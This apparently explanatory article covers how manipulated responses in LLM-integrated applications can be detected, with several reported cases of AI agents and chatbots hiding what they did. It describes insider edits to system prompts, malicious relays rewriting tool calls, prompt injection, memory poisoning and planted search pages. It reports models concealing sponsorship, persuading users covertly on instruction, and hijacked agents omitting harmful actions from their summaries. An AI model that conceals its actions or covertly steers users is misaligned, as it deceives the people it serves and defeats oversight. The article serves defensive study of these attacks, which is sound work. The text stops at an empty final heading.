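# Attack detectability: designing LLM-integrated applications so that manipulated responses can be noticed

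## Who can change a response in an application built on a language model?

An application built on a large language model has attack detectability if a check flags manipulated responses with high accuracy. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue a passage. People usually reach one through other software, called an LLM-integrated application, such as a shop's chatbot or a coding assistant. The application takes a user's query, adds instructions or data, sends everything to the model and returns the processed output. In *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) listed attack detectability among four properties that a safe application needs, along with integrity, source identification and utility preservation. They were concerned that, because the application sits between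 the user and the model, anyone who controls it, or controls what it reads, can change what the user gets.

### One question, four messages

Take a question from their experiments. A customer of an online shop is deciding between a banana and a pear and asks the shop's chatbot to compare them. This user query is P_U. The application picks out the product names, a step written f(P_U), and looks them up in the shop's database, which returns product descriptions, g(f(P_U)). It then combines query and descriptions into the prompt that goes to the model:

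P_A = α(P_U, g(f(P_U)))

Here α is the rule for assembling prompts chosen by the operator, who builds or runs the application. The model provider, who runs the model, returns a raw response R_L. The application may reformat or extend this response, an operation written as β, and the customer reads the result, R_A = β(R_L). In the honest run, the model's response described the vitamins and fibre in both fruits and left the choice to personal preference.

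P_A usually includes a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that guide the model throughout the conversation and that users normally do not see. The shop's system prompt told the model to act as a shopping chatbot and to refer to the supplied information in its answers. The shop also uses retrieval, which means fetching outside material, in this case its descriptions, and adding it to the prompt. The material can come from the operator's own database or the open web.

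Present-day applications often repeat this path several times for one question. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into eight stages, with loops in the middle. The model can return a tool call, which is a structured request that the application run a named function, such as a search or a payment. The application runs the function and puts the result into the next prompt. A single P_U can therefore lead to a series of prompts and raw responses before any R_A appears. The notation still works for each round, but foreign text can enter at many more points.

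### Places where someone can bend the response

A manipulated response is one steered toward a goal that someone other than the user chose and hid from the user.

The operator can change a response most directly. Jiang and colleagues use the term insider threat for manipulation by whoever controls the application, whether a dishonest developer or an intruder who has taken over an honest developer's system. An insider can alter the query or the system prompt before the model responds, or rewrite R_L afterwards. In one public case, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt on 14 May 2025 for Grok's statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized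 modification'* reported that whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process. xAI then promised to publish its system prompts.

In that case one company was both operator and model provider. Jiang and colleagues assume an honest provider, which simplifies the analysis but leaves out some threats. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to such systems, also counts the cloud provider's staff as insiders, because they could change configuration files or the model itself.

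A relay is an intermediary that forwards traffic between a client and a model provider. People use relays to get lower prices or to reach models that are unavailable in their region. The connections on either side of the relay are encrypted separately, and the relay decrypts a request before sending it on. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* that the relay can therefore change instructions, substitute another model or edit the response. They add that when several intermediaries handle a request, the client may be able to see a problem in the final response but not who caused it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, base their design for a sealed relay on the problem that a client cannot tell from the outside whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

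Some relays are dishonest. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 relays in which 9 (about 2%) injected malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. The share that injected calls is small, but many agents use relays. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) reports that roughly 88% of mainstream agents are set up to send traffic through a relay that the user has authorised.

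In an outsider threat, an attacker manipulates the response through data that an honest application reads, without needing to control the path. For example, if the attacker plants a sentence praising bananas in the shop's database, the application's retrieval step adds it to P_A. The best-known outsider threat is prompt injection, in which untrusted content enters the prompt and overrides the intended instructions. Someone can type such content directly, or leave it in a web page, a document or the output of a tool for the application to read later.

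Planted text can also work without containing an instruction, and on current models false evidence works much better than hidden instructions. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) inserted fabricated pages into the search results of 13 models answering questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The share of attacks that ended with the model recommending the planted product ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over the models, instructions hidden in a page succeeded 0.3% of the time, while a set of pages that cited one another, headed by an apparently authoritative source, succeeded 37.2%. The experiment guaranteed that the fabricated pages appeared in the search results, so these figures don't measure how often models would encounter such pages.

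A response can also be changed by anyone who manages to plant an entry in the assistant's stored memory. Many assistants keep facts about a user between conversations, so an entry planted once can keep affecting later responses. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, found in 60 days of email traffic, that tried to make an assistant remember a firm as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses that had put the prompts behind buttons offering to summarise a page. Microsoft counted attempts, and how many succeeded varied with the assistant and over time. The delay makes detection harder, since the click that planted the entry may come weeks before the response it distorts.

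### Who sees which message

The table follows the shop's query when a relay sits between the application and the provider.

| Party | P_U (user's query) | P_A (prompt to the model) | R_L (raw response) | R_A (response shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | yes | no | no | yes |
| Operator | yes | yes | as the relay delivers it | yes |
| Relay | only what P_A repeats | yes | yes | no |
| Model provider | only what P_A repeats | as the relay delivers it | yes | no |

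Neither the user nor the provider sees every message, a problem Jiang and colleagues call opacity. The provider never sees the user's original query, P_U. The application's prompt, P_A, may contain a passage marked as the user's words, but the provider cannot verify that passage and so cannot judge whether the prompt is faithful to the request. The user never sees the model's raw response, R_L, and so cannot tell whether an odd recommendation came from the model or was added afterwards. Comparing P_U with P_A, or R_L with the application's response, R_A, would expose an insider, but neither the user nor the provider holds both messages in either pair. Shield, the defence Jiang and colleagues propose, tries to bring those pairs together.

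Only the operator can make both comparisons, and in the insider case the operator is the suspected attacker. Detection is easier with an outsider threat, because an honest operator holds the retrieved data and all four messages and has every reason to check them. If a relay rewrites R_L, however, an honest operator passes on the altered text in good faith, and the operator's own records contain no sign of the change. When a coding assistant runs on a developer's own machine, the user and the operator may be the same person, and the relay is then the outside party on the message path.

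### The 2023 shopping experiment

Jiang and colleagues measured how far an insider could manipulate a model's responses. Their shopping chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They combined five question templates with five pairs of products, such as banana and pear, each in both orders, to make 50 basic queries. The test for product bias used 100 prompts. In that test, the insider tried to make the chatbot prefer one named product by adding the preference to the user's query, adding it to the system prompt, or having the model rewrite its finished response. The team also ran the chatbot without an attack, because a model can favor a product even without one.

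| Share of responses with the bias | GPT-3.5, human rating | GPT-4, human rating | GPT-3.5, automatic rating | GPT-4, automatic rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insider | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered query | 62% | 99% | 47% | 67% |
| Altered system prompt | 97% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Rewritten response | 83% | 80% | 68% | 53% |

For GPT-4, human raters found bias in none of the honest responses and in 80% to 100% of the manipulated ones. The automatic rater, GPT-3.5 asked to label each response as biased or not, found bias less often in every attacked condition. The biased responses also read as quite reasonable. One described bananas as more versatile and easier to find all year, but still called the choice a matter of taste. The manipulation would not have raised the bill enough to reveal the insider, since biasing GPT-4's responses through the system prompt used only about 2% more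 tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

The near-zero baseline may not generalize, because it comes from comparisons of fruit, drinks and snacks, where neither product is plainly better and a careful model will not pick one. When one product is better, an honest response should say so, which would shrink the gap between honest and manipulated responses.

The same experiments provide narrower evidence on outsiders. The team planted insults in the database, and human raters found the toxic content in 78% to 84% of GPT-3.5's responses and 88% to 100% of GPT-4's. These results show that planted data reaches the user, but they are weak evidence about subtle bias, because an insult is about the easiest manipulation to notice. The team did not test whether a poisoned database could create a product preference.

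Both models have long been superseded, but operators can still influence later models. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight in more than half of trials, even though it was nearly twice the price. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%.

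These rates are lower than those of 2023, but the operator in the newer tests only hinted, whereas the insider in the shop gave an explicit instruction. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instructed five frontier models to promote sponsored books, and the models did. A model that refused such instructions would help only against tampering with the prompt, because an insider could still edit R_L after it arrives.

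### What does not count as manipulation

The definition has two parts, someone else's aim and its concealment, and several things that look like manipulation lack one or the other.

Ordinary model error is unintentional. It includes the 2% of unattacked GPT-3.5 responses that showed a preference. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) measured a more systematic tendency for models to favour established brands without being asked to. A one-sided recommendation for a famous brand may therefore come from the model's own bias, and a detector that treated every one-sided response as an attack would raise false alarms.

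Personalisation serves the user's own purposes. Microsoft's examples are a preferred writing style and a rule such as always answering formally, which an assistant stores in the same memory that the promotional prompts are meant to alter. An entry naming a trusted source could come from the user's own choice or from a promotional prompt behind a button, and telling which requires knowing the entry's origin as well as its wording.

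Changes along the path can also be innocent. Wu, Zhao and colleagues point out that a relay may convert formats, reuse a stored response or switch to a fallback model that the user has accepted. The application likewise uses β to reformat responses. A difference between R_L and R_A is a reason to look closer, but it is manipulation only if the change serves a hidden aim.

Labelled advertising serves someone else's aim openly. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisements do not influence the answers, are labelled and are visually separate from them. If all of that holds, the response is not manipulated, but it would be if a sponsor's payment also shaped the answer without the user being told. Wu, Liu and colleagues draw a similar line from US Federal Trade Commission standards, under which a ranking that looks objective but depends on undisclosed payment can count as deceptive.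 In their tests, the models seldom disclosed the sponsorship themselves. GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus left it out 98% of the time, although it was reluctant to recommend the more expensive flight.

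## When can a manipulated response be told from an honest one?

Jiang and colleagues want three other properties alongside attack detectability. Integrity means nobody can improperly alter or destroy what the user and the model send. Source identification means both ends can verify where a message came from. Utility preservation means the defence does not make the application less useful, whether or not it is under attack. For Shield, they proved integrity and source identification from the security of digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message. They could measure detectability and utility but not prove them, because both depend on a language model's judgement.

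They want detection as well as signatures for defence in depth, meaning a further layer of protection behind the first. Detection is needed more than that phrase suggests, because an application exists to add things to the user's query. A signature on P_U shows that the customer's question arrived intact, but not whether the text beside it is a fair description of a banana or an order to praise bananas. A poisoned database entry can likewise reach the model next to a correctly signed query. A person or a model still has to compare the meaning of the prompt with that of the query, and that judgement can be wrong.

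### Accuracy for whom, and when?

The definition of attack detectability requires high accuracy, but a check can be highly accurate without detecting any manipulation. If a service manipulates 100 responses in a million, a check that never flags anything classifies 99.99% of the million correctly. A useful claim of detectability therefore needs to include both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

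Jiang and colleagues reported that Shield, with GPT-4 as the judge, flagged 99% to 100% of the biased runs in the shop. For honest runs, they instead reported the share of responses that addressed the customer's question, which was 100% with GPT-4 and 94% with GPT-3.5. When Shield flags a prompt, it drops the application's material and sends the model only the user's query, which the model can usually still answer. False alarms could therefore happen without lowering that share much.

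Detectability also depends on who is checking, since an honest operator can compare messages that the user never sees. Timing matters too, because a check that runs before the response goes out can block it, whereas an audit of stored records only finds the problem afterwards. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied such audits in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, with a detector that reads the record of an agent's finished tool calls.

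Manipulation may leave no evidence in a response's wording. In one condition of the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot kept the original, neutral descriptions of sponsored books but placed those books first in a carousel, so checking only the descriptions would have revealed nothing to flag.

### The overlap between honest and manipulated output

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one question has many possible responses, each with some probability. Let H be the distribution of responses from the honest application and M the distribution under manipulation. The total variation distance between them is

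TV(H, M) = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible response x. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no response can come from both.

Here is a small invented example, with the shop's responses sorted into three kinds.

| Response | Honest (H) | Manipulated (M) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Prefers the banana | 10% | 55% | 45 points |
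| Prefers the pear | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

The differences add up to 90 points, and half of that gives a distance of 0.45. A check that flags every response preferring the banana has a detection rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a gap of 45 points. If it also flags the pear responses, the detection rate rises to 60% but the false-alarm rate rises to 20%, so the gap shrinks to 40 points. If it flags every response, both rates are 100% and the gap is zero.

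No rule based on these three kinds can beat 45 points. Each response that a check flags adds M(x) to the detection rate and H(x) to the false-alarm rate, so the gap is widest when the check flags exactly those responses that are likelier under manipulation. That widest gap is the total variation distance:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(H, M)

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies this inequality to software that tries to recognise AI-written essays. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) expresses the same limit as the probability of guessing correctly. If honest and manipulated responses are equally common, the best possible judge is right with probability ½(1 + TV), or 72.5% in the example. A better algorithm can only approach this limit, but observing more of each response can raise it. Sorting responses into three kinds discards their wording, so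 a check that reads the whole text might find a larger distance between honest and manipulated responses.

The inequality describes what a judge could detect with perfect knowledge of both distributions, which no real judge has. In the 2023 shop experiment, human raters could tell GPT-4's responses to the altered query from the honest ones almost perfectly, so the distance was close to 1. On the same responses, the automatic rater missed about a third of the biased ones. Unlike a customer choosing fruit, the human raters were also looking for bias.

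Failing to notice manipulation is therefore weak evidence that it was undetectable. Garland similarly notes that a classifier's poor result may reflect a poor classifier. A good result is more informative, because any gap a check achieves is a lower bound on the distance between manipulated and honest responses.

### Honest applications differ from one another

So far H has stood for a single honest application whose behaviour the checker knows. An outside checker usually doesn't know which of a family of honest applications it is dealing with. For example, one shop may tell its chatbot to be brief and another to be enthusiastic. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model, and much of the test's design deals with this problem. Honest providers use different randomness settings and repetition penalties and add their own default instructions,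 usually without documenting any of this.

Even the phrasing of a question can change a model's answers. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a small open model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two versions of the question that most people would treat as the same. In 168,700 responses to each version, the share of "Yes" was about 87.0% for one and 94.8% for the other. With that many responses, a standard statistical test is certain to detect this real difference, even though nobody had manipulated the responses.

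Garland shows that if a check must keep its false-alarm rate below some limit for every honest source, its detection rate cannot exceed that limit plus the distance from manipulated output to the nearest honest source. In Garland's example, the limit is 1% and the distance is 0.05, so the check can catch at most 6% of manipulated responses. For the shop, the nearest honest source might be a rival whose chatbot promotes bananas without having been manipulated. A checker who knows how this shop's chatbot normally responds has an easier task, because they can ignore the rival.

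### When a service alters only some responses

A checker can also collect many responses to learn whether a service manipulates them at all, without having to identify which ones.

If the service alters only a fraction a of its responses, its output follows the mixture (1 − a)H + aM. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* for a provider that swaps models at random, and point out that the mixture moves closer to honest output as the altered share falls. The total variation distance between the mixture and H is a × TV(H, M), which is never more than a.

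Now take n independent responses. The probability that the service altered none of them is (1 − a)^n. A sample of this kind has exactly the distribution that an honest service would produce, so a test will flag it no more often than it flags an honest service. Only the remaining samples can contribute anything to the gap:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − (1 − a)^n

Both rates here are for flagging the service as a whole. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives a rule that leads to the same bound: if two independent observations have distances a and b, the distance for the pair is at most a + b − ab.

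If a service alters one response in 10,000, the gap is at most 1 percentage point with 100 responses, 63 points with 10,000, and 95 points with 30,000. These figures are optimistic because they assume that an altered response is unmistakable. Kontorovich's example of a case that reaches the bound meets this assumption, because a feature appears with probability 1/n in one distribution and never in the other.

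Subtle alterations take far more data to detect. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argued that enough samples make detection possible whenever some distance remains. Garland estimates that a distance of δ per response requires on the order of 1/δ² responses, or roughly 100 million when δ is one in 10,000. Where a case falls between the two extremes depends on how strong the evidence in individual responses is, according to *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026). Evidence from responses that are strong evidence on their own grows in proportion to n, the number of responses, while evidence from many faint hints grows only in proportion to √n.

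The experiments in *API-TAIL* show that actual detection rates can fall far below the upper bound. When a provider used a substitute model for 10% of responses, the upper bound on the detection rate with 200 responses was practically 100%. In one setting with short responses, the test flagged the service 33% of the time when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and essentially always when it came from another model family.

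The independence assumption is also optimistic. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely audit questions and answers those honestly. For an auditor facing such a provider, a is zero, and collecting more responses does not help. In less hostile conditions, the number of responses an auditor should collect depends on cost as well as statistics.

### What an alarm is worth when manipulation is rare

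Suppose an application sends out 1,000,000 responses, 100 of which an attacker has manipulated, and a check judges each response individually. The check flags 95% of the manipulated responses and 1% of the honest ones. That gap of 94 percentage points would be excellent by the standards above.

| | Manipulated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
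| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In general, with base rate π, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F, the share of alarms that are real is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Improving the detection rate barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a check caught all 100 manipulated responses, only 1.0% of its alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 honest responses to about one in 10,500.

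The argument is old in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. Axelsson (2000) illustrated the argument with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

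Published evaluations of AI security tools tend to hide how far false alarms can outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, because attacks are common in their test data. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors ranked an attacked session above an honest one 87.9% of the time, but with 2% of sessions under attack, it raised about 12 false alarms for every real one. Changing the proportion of difficult honest sessions moved the share of alarms that were real between 3.9% and 11.7%.

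*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows the same decline for a prompt injection detector that examines text before it reaches the model. With the same detector and threshold, 89.3% of alarms were real when one text in ten was an injection, 43.1% when one in a hundred was, and 7.0% when one in a thousand was.

The 95% detection rate in the worked example is probably too high. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues that the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate is the one that matters for deployment, because most of the text passing through a system that screens everything is harmless. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that several prompt-injection detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its test set was a deliberately difficult mixture, so detection rates may be higher in an ordinary application. If a check on responses caught 12.5% of attacks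 at that false-alarm rate, about one alarm in 800 would be real in the worked example.

A weak alarm is still useful. In the worked example, an alarm raises the probability of manipulation nearly a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%. An operator could send the 10,094 flagged responses to a second check with the same detection and false-alarm rates. If the two checks' mistakes were independent, the second would flag about 190 responses, of which 90 would be manipulated. But two checks that read the same text are likely to wrongly flag the same odd but honest responses, so the second check needs to use different evidence.

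### Three hard cases

Schnell notes that a response cannot prove manipulation if an honest source could also have produced it. For example, an honest chatbot might recommend a famous brand of running shoe 60% of the time, and an insider might raise that to 100%. A single recommendation for the brand is then only 1.67 times as likely under manipulation. If one response in 10,000 is manipulated, seeing the recommendation raises the probability that this response was manipulated to about 1.7 in 10,000.

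Repeating the query helps, because an honest chatbot that recommends the brand 60% of the time would do so twenty times in a row only about once in 27,000 attempts, if its responses were independent. But a checker needs a trusted reference to learn that 60% rate. And the checker can't assume that honest responses are nearly clean, although they were for fruit. Jiang and colleagues also tested an application that answers questions about documents, and even without an attack, human raters found disinformation in 12% of GPT-3.5's responses and 8% of GPT-4's.

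A relay that alters one field in otherwise genuine output poses a different problem. *Rewriting the Response Path* studied changes to the part of a response that a coding agent executes. In one set of programming tasks, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened behaviour, and nothing visible to the developer revealed it. Detectors that inspected the content caught only 30% of the tampering on coding tasks. The paper's conclusion that such tampering cannot be caught after the fact is slightly too strong, because the researchers could count the weakened solutions by testing for a behaviour they already knew about. A developer usually doesn't know which behaviour to test for, and an honest model may sometimes write the same insecure line of code.

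A trustworthy copy of what the provider sent would help, whereas extra text from the same response would add little because the rest of it is genuine. Honest relays deliver the same executable field the provider sent, and this one delivers a different field. For the pair of messages, the distance between honest and manipulated operation is therefore 1, so one response is enough to tell them apart. The comparison has to ignore harmless reformatting, or it will raise false alarms about honest relays.

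Finally, a chatbot whose operator openly favours its own products may give the same recommendation, word for word, as one whose operator hides that policy. The total variation distance between the two texts is zero, yet only the concealed version is manipulation, because the definition depends on what the user knew. Salvi and colleagues included the open version in their second study, warning shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products and labelling those products "Sponsored". A checker can tell the two operators apart only by looking at such notices and labels, together with the instructions behind the recommendation.

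In all three cases, the response alone contains too little evidence to show whether it was manipulated, so the application's design has to supply more. A reference or a provenance record can settle whether an individual response was manipulated, provided the manipulator does not control it too. Many observations can make up for weak evidence in each one, but together they provide evidence about the service as a whole rather than about individual responses. For example, a large sample may establish that an operator manipulates some responses without identifying which customers received them.

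## Do users notice manipulated responses?

Users usually don't notice manipulated responses. In the 2023 shopping experiment, human raters recognised nearly all of GPT-4's biased responses, but their task was to find bias, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a book is focused on choosing one. In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,012 participants to measure what such users notice.

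### The bookshop experiments

The participants lived in the United States and read ebooks regularly. Each searched a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one book to receive after the study. Without their knowledge, the software randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the other books displayed, and someone choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

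One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the open-weight models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. For one of these groups, the chatbot only placed the sponsored book first. For another, its system prompt contained instructions to steer people toward sponsored books and never admit it. The last two groups used variants of this persuasive chatbot. The open variant carried the warning and "Sponsored" labels already described. The concealed variant's prompt contained instructions to be subtle enough that nobody would notice a bias.

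Afterwards, all participants answered whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes ticked the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of ticked books that were sponsored, and participants who answered no scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Correct picks among those who reported bias | Detection accuracy |
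|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat persuasion, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page, with no significant difference among the five models. The chat format itself had little effect, since a chatbot that only reordered the books led to about the same share of sponsored choices as the search page. Concealment somewhat reduced the persuasive chatbot's influence, but people still chose sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance, and detection accuracy fell by roughly half.

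Only 22.3% of the persuaded group reported any bias in the chatbot's responses. Those who did could usually tell what it was pushing, and were right in 80.1% of their picks.

Every group in the study was steered in some way, so there is no clean false-alarm rate. The closest substitute comes from the two placement groups, where about 11% of participants reported bias and their picks were not much better than guesswork. If people report bias roughly 11% of the time when the text contains none, detection exceeded false alarms by about 11 points for the persuasive chatbot. For the concealed variant, the gap was 3 or 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

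By that measure, a complaint of bias is weak evidence of manipulation, because manipulated customers are only about twice as likely to make one as unmanipulated customers. A complaint that names a product could be stronger evidence. If one sponsor had paid a real shop to promote its books, complaints from manipulated customers would concentrate on that sponsor's titles, while other complaints would be spread across the catalogue. An operator or consumer group that collected complaints could look for such a concentration, even though few customers complain. The bookshop experiments could not test this, because the sponsored books changed from person to person.

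### Why shoppers missed it

The manipulation left visible signs. Under open-ended persuasion, the chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than its descriptions of the others, and emotional or superlative praise was far more common in them. But praise may not have been the main influence on shoppers' choices. The features most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own techniques in each conversation. If it is causal, shoppers watching for exaggerated praise would miss the techniques that influenced them most.

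About three quarters of the participants used AI assistants at least a few times a week, so inexperience with chatbots is not a good explanation for how few noticed the bias. The 22.3% may even overstate how many people would notice in practice, because the survey asked participants directly whether they had noticed a bias, which a real shop wouldn't do. On the other hand, the stakes were low, and a person choosing a pension might read more carefully than one choosing a free novel.

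The participants also had little reason to complain afterwards. Salvi and colleagues let everyone swap their book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the persuaded group, the share keeping the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. A customer who is happy with a purchase has no bad outcome to investigate, so an operator who pushes acceptable products may go unnoticed for a long time.

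In an older experiment, people also often failed to notice advertising. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that worked product placements into its responses, comparing versions with labelled ads, unlabelled ads and no ads among 179 participants. Even with an advertising disclosure on the screen, 49.15% noticed no ads. People often saw the products but didn't think of them as advertising.

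Several participants asked the chatbot about its advertising and largely ignored the disclosure. Asking the chatbot is natural, but it is a poor check because the operator's instructions also control its answer. The persuasive chatbot in the bookshop, for example, was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade users.

### Agents that leave things out

An agent that sends emails or edits files can do harm that its final response doesn't mention. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) calls a successful prompt injection covert if the final response gives no sign of the injected action, and overt if the response reveals it.

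Most success figures for prompt injection don't separate attacks that users could notice from covert ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tried to count covert successes. In one of its 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to search for a missing email.

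An attempt usually counted as successful only if software confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the final response concealed it. Seven scenarios required only the harmful action, so not every success was shown to be concealed. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

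These rates are an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The entrants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked providers to switch off their extra filters. All 13 models are also older than the current generation. The rates count cases in which the response contained nothing for a user to notice. No users read the responses, so the rates do not measure how often people miss signs of manipulation that are present.

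Hijacked agents sometimes revealed what they had done. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its response also passed the concealment test about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude models that were harder to hijack were also more likely to reveal a hijacking, but Amazon's models showed the opposite pattern. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that resists attacks well will reveal the ones that succeed.

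The application, not the model, should list the actions taken, because text that hijacks an agent can also shape the agent's account of what it did. The application runs every tool call itself, so it can compile the list from its own records. Many interfaces show a history of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these too long and complex for people to inspect. A useful list would be short and cover only actions that changed something outside the conversation, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. In the email scenario, a single line showing that the agent had marked the contract message as read would stand out, because the user had only asked for a summary.

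This recommendation is an inference from the competition, which did not test whether people read such lists. A list of edited files would not show a coding agent's user which line was unsafe. A dishonest operator could also falsify the list, so it protects only against outsiders who plant text in an honest application.

### Warnings during a conversation

If people rarely notice manipulation unaided, an interface could point it out. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built such an interface, called DISARM, and tested it with 488 people. Each participant chose a topic they felt unsure about and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to push them toward a harmful view, such as one favoring high-risk financial decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought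 a related statement was, from 0 to 100.

The 250 people without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's hidden aim. The 238 people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less.

After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displays a notice in the middle of the screen warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifying the kind of pressure in the latest reply. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting the reader and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary in the corner shows the number of flagged replies.

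Twelve interviews with users of a prototype led to this arrangement:

- **Tags.** People paid most attention to tags directly beneath a message, which took no effort to read. They rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic so far, and found the amount of information overwhelming.
- **Explanations.** They wanted the explanation attached to the exact words in the original reply, with further detail only on request.
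- **Interruptions.** Most accepted one compulsory notice but not repeated ones, and the prototype's notice sometimes appeared before they had finished reading. The final version waits longer and makes everything after the first notice optional.

The prototype's chatbot had also been so blatant that people noticed the manipulation on their own and lost interest in the explanations, so the team made it subtler for the main experiment.

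The large effect depended on information that no deployed interface would have. Before each reply, the manipulating agent wrote a plan naming any tactic and hidden incentive it would use, and DISARM drew its warnings from that plan. The team also tried to recognise the tactics from the text alone, but failed. The experiment therefore estimates how much a warning helps once something else has detected the manipulation.

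The study also leaves open whether the warnings helped people judge advice or only made them distrust the chatbot. Participants with DISARM rated the advice as more biased and trusted the chatbot's intentions less, and they were right on both counts. But every chatbot in the study was manipulative, so a person who stopped believing anything it wrote would have scored as well as one who could tell good advice from bad. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds just after reading that it was manipulating them.

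Messages from people with DISARM suggest that they quietly discounted what the chatbot said more than they openly resisted it. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, 40.5% contained no pushback and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. An application that investigates only after users object would miss many people who have privately stopped trusting it.

### Disclosing the aim

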